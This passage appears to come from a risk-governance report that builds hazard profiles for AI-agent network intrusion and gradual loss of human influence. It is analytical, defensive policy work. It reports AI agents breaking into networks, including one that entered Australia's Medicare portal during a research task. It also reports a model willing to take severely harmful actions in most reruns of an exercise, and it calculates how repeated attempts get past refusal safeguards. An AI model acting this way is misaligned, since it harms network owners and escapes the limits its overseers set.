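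| | Regulator | Database | In both | Different incidents recorded | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 88 | 200 |
| Year 2 | 90 | 80 | 36 | 134 | 200 |

The number of recorded incidents rises by 52%, but the estimated total doesn't change, so the increase probably comes from better reporting. The method assumes that the sources record incidents independently. Two databases that draw on the same newspapers would overlap more than independent ones would, and the estimate would be too low.

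Another check is to compare minor incidents with ones that are hard to hide, such as deaths. If reports of wrong appointments triple while deaths stay level, people may simply have become more willing to report small failures. But serious AI incidents are rare, so analysts may need several years of data before they can trust the comparison.

When a database changes its definition of a severe incident, raters should apply the new definition to earlier years so that the counts can be compared. Suppose a database records 100 severe incidents in one year, then widens its definition and records 130 the next. If raters recode the first year under the new definition and find 125, the real increase is 4% rather than 30%. If the archive is too large to recode in full, they can recode a random sample.

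Recoding every incident takes much less work with a language model, which is one reason Mylius gives for building the classifier. But a model update can change how definitions are applied without anyone intending it. In 2025 the classifier used the latest version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, so an update could have made ratings harsher even though the written scale stayed the same. As with a change of benchmark, database maintainers should record the model version and run the old and new versions on the same incidents before switching.

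## A worked hazard profile for network intrusion by AI agents

Network intrusion is a good hazard to profile in full because it passed the UN's entry tests more easily than the other AI candidates and, by late 2026, had some of the best data. Some entries in the profile are established, which means a public body or a company already uses or publishes them. Others are proposals, and a few fields have to stay empty.

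### The definition and its boundary

The proposed definition has two sentences, the maximum in the UN's original template:

Network intrusion by AI agents is entry into a computer network without its owner's permission, in which AI agents choose and carry out most of the steps. It includes intrusions that a person ordered and ones that nobody intended.

The word "choose" excludes older automatic attacks. Computer worms have spread by themselves for decades, but most follow steps that a programmer fixed in advance. "Carry out" excludes cases where a person asks a chatbot to write a hacking tool and then uses it themselves.

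The second exclusion greatly affects the count. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the most common use was making attack tools such as malware, which 67.3% of the accounts (about 560) did. Some of these accounts may also have run agents, but counting all 832 as intrusions by agents would include many people who only had help writing software.

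An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina clearly meets the definition. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports an account of it from an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker picked the target and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it how, and the agent succeeded within 90 minutes. The espionage campaign that used Claude also qualifies, although its operators intervened at a few points.

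The phrase "most of the steps" needs a rule for borderline cases. An investigator could record an intrusion as agent-led if people chose the goal and target and made only a few decisions along the way, as human-led if a person approved each step, and as mixed otherwise. The main total would include only agent-led intrusions, with the number of mixed ones published next to it.

Investigators will often have to write "unknown". At present, agents tend to be easy to detect because they search a network exhaustively and set off many alarms. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that this may change if attackers start to prefer stealth (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A fall in recorded agent-led intrusions could then mean only that attackers had made their agents harder to detect.

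Under the definition, whether an event counts as an intrusion depends on whether the owner of the affected network had given permission. The agent doesn't have to escape from anything, so the testing incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could count even though no model escaped.

### The completed fields

The codes that begin with TL come from the UN's list of technological hazards on PreventionWeb.

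| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Code | AI0101 | Proposed |
| Synonym | Agentic cyberattack | Established |
| Cause | Who set the goal; how much a person directed, at the start and when harm occurred; departures from the user's and the developer's instructions; active safeguards | Proposed |
| Metric | Networks entered per month, with failed attempts counted separately | Proposed |
| Numerical limit | None | Empty |
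| Treaty | UN Convention against Cybercrime, adopted in 2024 | Established |
| Drivers | Cheap, capable open models; illegal resale of access to commercial models; ready-made attack software | Established |
| Hazards that can trigger it | Supply chain attack (TL0105), social engineering (TL0107) | Codes established, links proposed |
| Hazards it can trigger | Data breach (TL0102), observed; infrastructure failure (TL0207), power outage (TL0209) and emergency telecommunications failure (TL0211), expected | Codes established, links proposed |
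| Amplifying link | Theft of model weights makes intrusions likelier (expected) | Proposed |
| Spread mechanism | Many networks share the same software or supplier | Proposed |
| Measures | Patching, access controls, monitoring | Established |
| Severity | Seven levels, each ten times the one below | Proposed |
| Monitoring bodies | National cyber agencies, police, privacy regulators, AI companies | Established |
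| Coordinating agency | None | Empty |

The UN's codes for cyber hazards end at TL0107, so TL0108 would be next. But only the UN can assign that code, and it might use it for something else. None of the UN's eight hazard types uses the letters AI, so a separate scheme can use those letters without causing confusion.

The cybercrime convention covers illegal access only when it is intentional, so it applies to the spies but probably not to the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal during a research task. A profile that named the treaty without stating this limit would imply that the law covers the whole hazard.

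The UK already has its own severity levels for cyber incidents. The NCSC handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025 and classed 204 as "nationally significant", up from 89 the year before. It classed 18 of those as "highly significant", according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. The top level is "national cyber emergency", according to CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report*. These levels help a national agency allocate its staff, but they are poorly suited to comparing incidents across countries, because an attack that is nationally significant in Iceland might be only locally significant in India.

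The proposed scale uses the seven levels for deaths described earlier and counts each $10 million in financial losses as one death, the rate in most of Wisakanto's table. The hypothetical attack on emergency calls, with 60 deaths, is at level 2, and the hypothetical $5 billion attack on banks, equivalent to 500 deaths, is at level 3. Anyone who disagrees with that order can change the rate. The record would also give the number of organisations broken into and the number of people affected, because investigators usually know these first.

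Many bodies monitor this hazard, but each sees only part of it. Anthropic can ban its own customers but can't observe someone who runs an open model on a private computer. Matias and Zhang therefore argue that reports should come from everyone involved in deploying AI, and they point out that no standards exist for AI incidents. There is also no coordinating agency, so nobody is responsible for combining the partial records.

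### What the 2026 figures can support

The indicator fields use the six kinds of measurement described earlier.

| Kind | Latest value | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in 12 of 12 runs | The model can do this without human help when nobody defends the network |
| Tendency to misbehave | Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of reruns of one exercise, and two newer models in about 30% | A comparison of those models in that exercise |
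| Safeguards | Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in OpenAI's tests | An improvement on the 59% that an older model refused |
| Exposure | Empty | |
| Near misses | Empty | |
| Realised losses | Japan: 830 breach reports in 16 days, up from fewer than 200 a month | A sharp rise in reports, with an unknown share due to agents |

The exposure field is empty. Matias and Zhang write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, but that figure doesn't tell us how many hospital or company networks the tools can reach.

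#### The simulated network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than earlier ones and no weaknesses planted by its designers. Two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The numbers of runs are small, as The Next Web's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) shows. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that finished. If the runs were independent, the true success rate *p* could be as low as the value at which 12 successes in a row would happen 5% of the time:

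p¹² = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.78.

The result is therefore good evidence of a success rate above about 78%, but only on this network under the test's conditions. AISI had switched off the safeguards that the public version of the model has. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes.

The lack of defenders probably matters most. An earlier AISI account of its simulated networks listed as a limitation that models aren't penalized for setting off alerts. Real agents set off many, which gives a security team a chance to stop them. If a team had caught nine of the 12 runs in time, the success rate would have been 25%. Nobody knows the real figure, so the result belongs under capability and can't be used as an estimate of the chance that a company loses its data.

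Even so, the result should change the entry under "measures". The NCSC stated in November that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Zero Energy followed many of those practices, and the NCSC had reviewed its design. The entry should therefore be "proven" against the attackers of autumn 2026 and only "partial" against the strongest models. The title of the NCSC's response to the test, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), suggests that it drew a similar conclusion.

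Zero Energy's success rate can't show further progress, because it had already reached 100% when AISI published it. Time and cost still can. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At $168 per run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs.

Harder tests leave more room to measure improvement. On one set of challenges, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra at the "Easy" level, and from 17% to 39% at "Hard". Neither model solved a challenge at the "Elite" level, so the first success there would be worth recording. GPT-6 Astra solved only 30% of the "Medium" challenges, a smaller share than at "Hard", so the designers' labels do not always match how difficult the challenges are for models.

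#### Safeguards and repeated attempts

A refusal rate of 91.5% sounds high. OpenAI measured it on requests designed to get around the model's safeguards, and about nine in 100 got through, compared with 41 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

Real attempts are not independent, because a request that fails once may keep failing and the company may close the account. The CrowdStrike analyst told Johnson that attackers who use older models do start a new session and try again, and that this works well enough for many of them. A better indicator would be the share of determined attackers who succeed within a day, which testers could measure by giving a group of specialists that much time.

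#### Attack reports and official warnings

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or at most seven a day. This increase is strong evidence that something changed, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

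The figure can't show how many of the reports involve AI agents, because it combines attacks by agents with ordinary hacking. One intrusion at a software supplier could also lead a hundred customers to file reports, and companies that have read about AI attacks may look harder for breaches and find old ones. At the spring rate, 16 days would have brought about 107 reports, which leaves roughly 720 to explain. Agents could account for nearly all of these or for a much smaller part.

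The NCSC's warning is more specific about the cause but less so about the amount. Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026) wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that their agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Neither Martin nor Johnson reports a figure for the rise. An analyst can record the direction of the change and the date of the statement, but can't plot the change or compare it with Japan's count.

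Earlier statements from British officials show how long recognition can take:

- On September 22, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that a comparable rise in attacks had not appeared.
- On November 3, experts had still not observed a rise in attacks to match the number of newly found flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.
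- On November 24, the NCSC reported the marked rise and dated it from September.

The first two statements don't strictly contradict the third, because attacks could have increased more slowly than patches did. But a reader who relied on the first two would have thought for most of the autumn that the attacks hadn't started.

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued its own warning on December 5. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. This supports the expected links from intrusion to power outages and infrastructure failure, although targeted systems are not necessarily shut down. The FBI and NCSC warnings may not be independent observations, since agencies share information and may have drawn on some of the same attacks.

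### One trigger, and when it would have fired

Japan's reports are the only one of these series with both a baseline and a recent count, so the trigger has to use them. The proposed rule is:

> If reports of unauthorised access in any 30-day period exceed twice the baseline, the regulator examines a random sample of 50 reports within a week and tells other countries' cyber agencies what it finds.

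The baseline is 200 reports in 30 days, the top of the spring range, so the limit is 400, twice the baseline. If reports varied only by chance, a limit of about 242, three standard deviations above the baseline, would be enough. A wider margin is sensible because breach reports arrive in clusters.

To calculate the date, assume that reports stayed at the spring rate until the end of September, about 6.7 a day, and then arrived evenly at 51.9 a day. With each day of October, the 30-day window gains 51.9 reports and loses 6.7. After *d* days, the trigger fires if

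200 + (51.9 − 6.7) × d > 400,

which gives d > 4.4. It would have fired on October 5, 50 days before the NCSC's warning and 61 days before the FBI's.

The rise was so steep that a different limit would not change the trigger date much. With a limit of three times the baseline, the trigger would have fired on October 9 if reports arrived evenly. If they did not, it would still have fired by October 16, when the total for October alone had reached 830. It could have fired in September or earlier if reports had already risen by then.

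This result is less impressive than it looks, mainly because of hindsight. Anyone who has seen the October figures can choose a limit that those figures cross, so the regulator should first run the rule on several past years and count the false alarms. The calculation also assumes that someone checked the total every day. If the total had been reviewed only at the end of each month, the trigger would have fired on October 31. Japan's figures also might not have given other countries useful warning if the attackers had been interested only in Japan.

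The trigger starts an investigation rather than a public alarm because the reports don't record whether an AI agent led the breach. If 30 of the 50 sampled breaches turned out to be agent-led, the estimated share would be 60%, give or take 14 percentage points, or about 380 to 610 of the 830 breaches. That would be enough evidence to justify warning hospitals in other countries.

Britain could use the same rule. The NCSC was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week in 2026, roughly the same rate as the previous autumn, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Twice the baseline would be about 34 in 30 days. If the NCSC published the count monthly, outsiders could check whether the "marked rise" crossed that threshold.

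A capability trigger would have come too late for this wave of attacks, because AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, at least a month after the rise in Japan. The NCSC linked the rise in Britain to cheap open models and illegally resold access, and the strongest new models may have contributed little to it. A more useful early sign would be the best open model's performance on AISI's older, easier network, which a model first completed in April.

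The Zero Energy result is more useful for a forecast. In 2025, AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones. If that gap applied here, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's result between mid-May and mid-September 2027, and nobody could restore its safeguards on every copy. AISI has since measured a narrower gap, but cautioned that open models may not repeat the most recent jumps. The profile should therefore list these dates as a forecast and add a probability once someone is willing to give one.

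### A second profile: gradual loss of human influence

Gradual loss of human influence over institutions was the hardest candidate to judge by the UN's tests, and a short profile shows why.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A lasting decline in people's ability to understand, change or reverse an institution's decisions as AI systems take over its work | Proposed |
| Cause | Usually no one sets it as a goal, and no system has to break an instruction | Proposed |
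| Drivers | Lower costs, competition, staff who lose practice | Proposed |
| Amplifying link | Infrastructure failure does more harm if staff cannot take over (expected) | Proposed |
| Measures | Laws that reserve decisions for people; practice in working without AI | Partial |
| Metric | | Empty: no agreed measure |
| Numerical limit | | Empty: needs a metric |
| Severity | | Empty: deaths and money miss most of the harm |
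| Indicator values | | Empty: no comparable series |
| Trigger | | Empty: needs a baseline |
| Monitoring body | | Empty: nobody has the task |

Most of the empty fields are empty because there is no metric. Without one, there can be no limit, baseline or trigger, and it's hard to assign an agency to monitor something it can't measure. Counting events wouldn't help, because this hazard is a standing condition.

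It may be possible to develop the missing metric for a single institution. Suppose an AI system recommends decisions on benefit claims and clerks can overrule it. They overrule 8% of its recommendations in the first year and 1% in the third, which could mean that the system has improved or that the clerks have stopped checking. To find out which, a manager could slip in 100 recommendations known to be wrong each year, while making sure that no real claimant is affected. If the clerks catch 80 of them in the first year and 35 in the third, they have lost influence over the decisions, however accurate the system has become. The office could also switch the system off for one day a year and record how many claims the staff can still decide.

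Combining such results for a whole country is much harder. Someone would have to decide how much a court counts compared with a parking office, and whether automating a service is a loss if voters chose it. More data wouldn't settle those questions. A country could still fill in the indicator field by publishing the results for each institution separately, without a national total.

### What can be ranked

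The intrusion profile has values for four of the six kinds of indicator, and the profile for loss of influence has none. This gap in knowledge is a reason to fund research on loss of influence, but it doesn't show which hazard is more dangerous. A website that sorted hazards by their latest figures and treated empty fields as zero would always put loss of influence last, so hazards without figures should have their own list.

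An analyst can also compare two attacks by severity level, two models on the same simulated network, or two months of reports collected under the same rules. Comparing Japan with Britain would take more work, because Japan counts breach reports and Britain counts incidents that its cyber agency handled.

Nobody can yet rank the two hazards by overall risk. For intrusion, there is no estimate of the probability of a very severe event, which AISI's success rate doesn't measure. For loss of influence, there is no estimate of either the probability or the scale of harm. The experts in Noetel's survey rated similar categories by severity, and put weapons and cyberattacks near the top and overreliance on AI twentieth of 24. But they were asked about harm up to September 2030, which favours hazards that act quickly. The harm from a slow loss of influence could be small by 2030 and very large by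 2050.

Network intrusion and dependence on AI can be partly compared where both lead to the same harm. Suppose an intrusion shuts down a hospital's computers for two days. Two patients die if the staff regularly practise working on paper, but ten die if the staff have come to depend on AI systems and can no longer work without them. The lost practice then accounts for eight of the ten deaths, and the hospital can compare the cost of regular drills with the cost of better network security. This method doesn't work for a court whose judges have stopped questioning an AI system's advice, because the main harm there may be unfair rulings that nobody notices.
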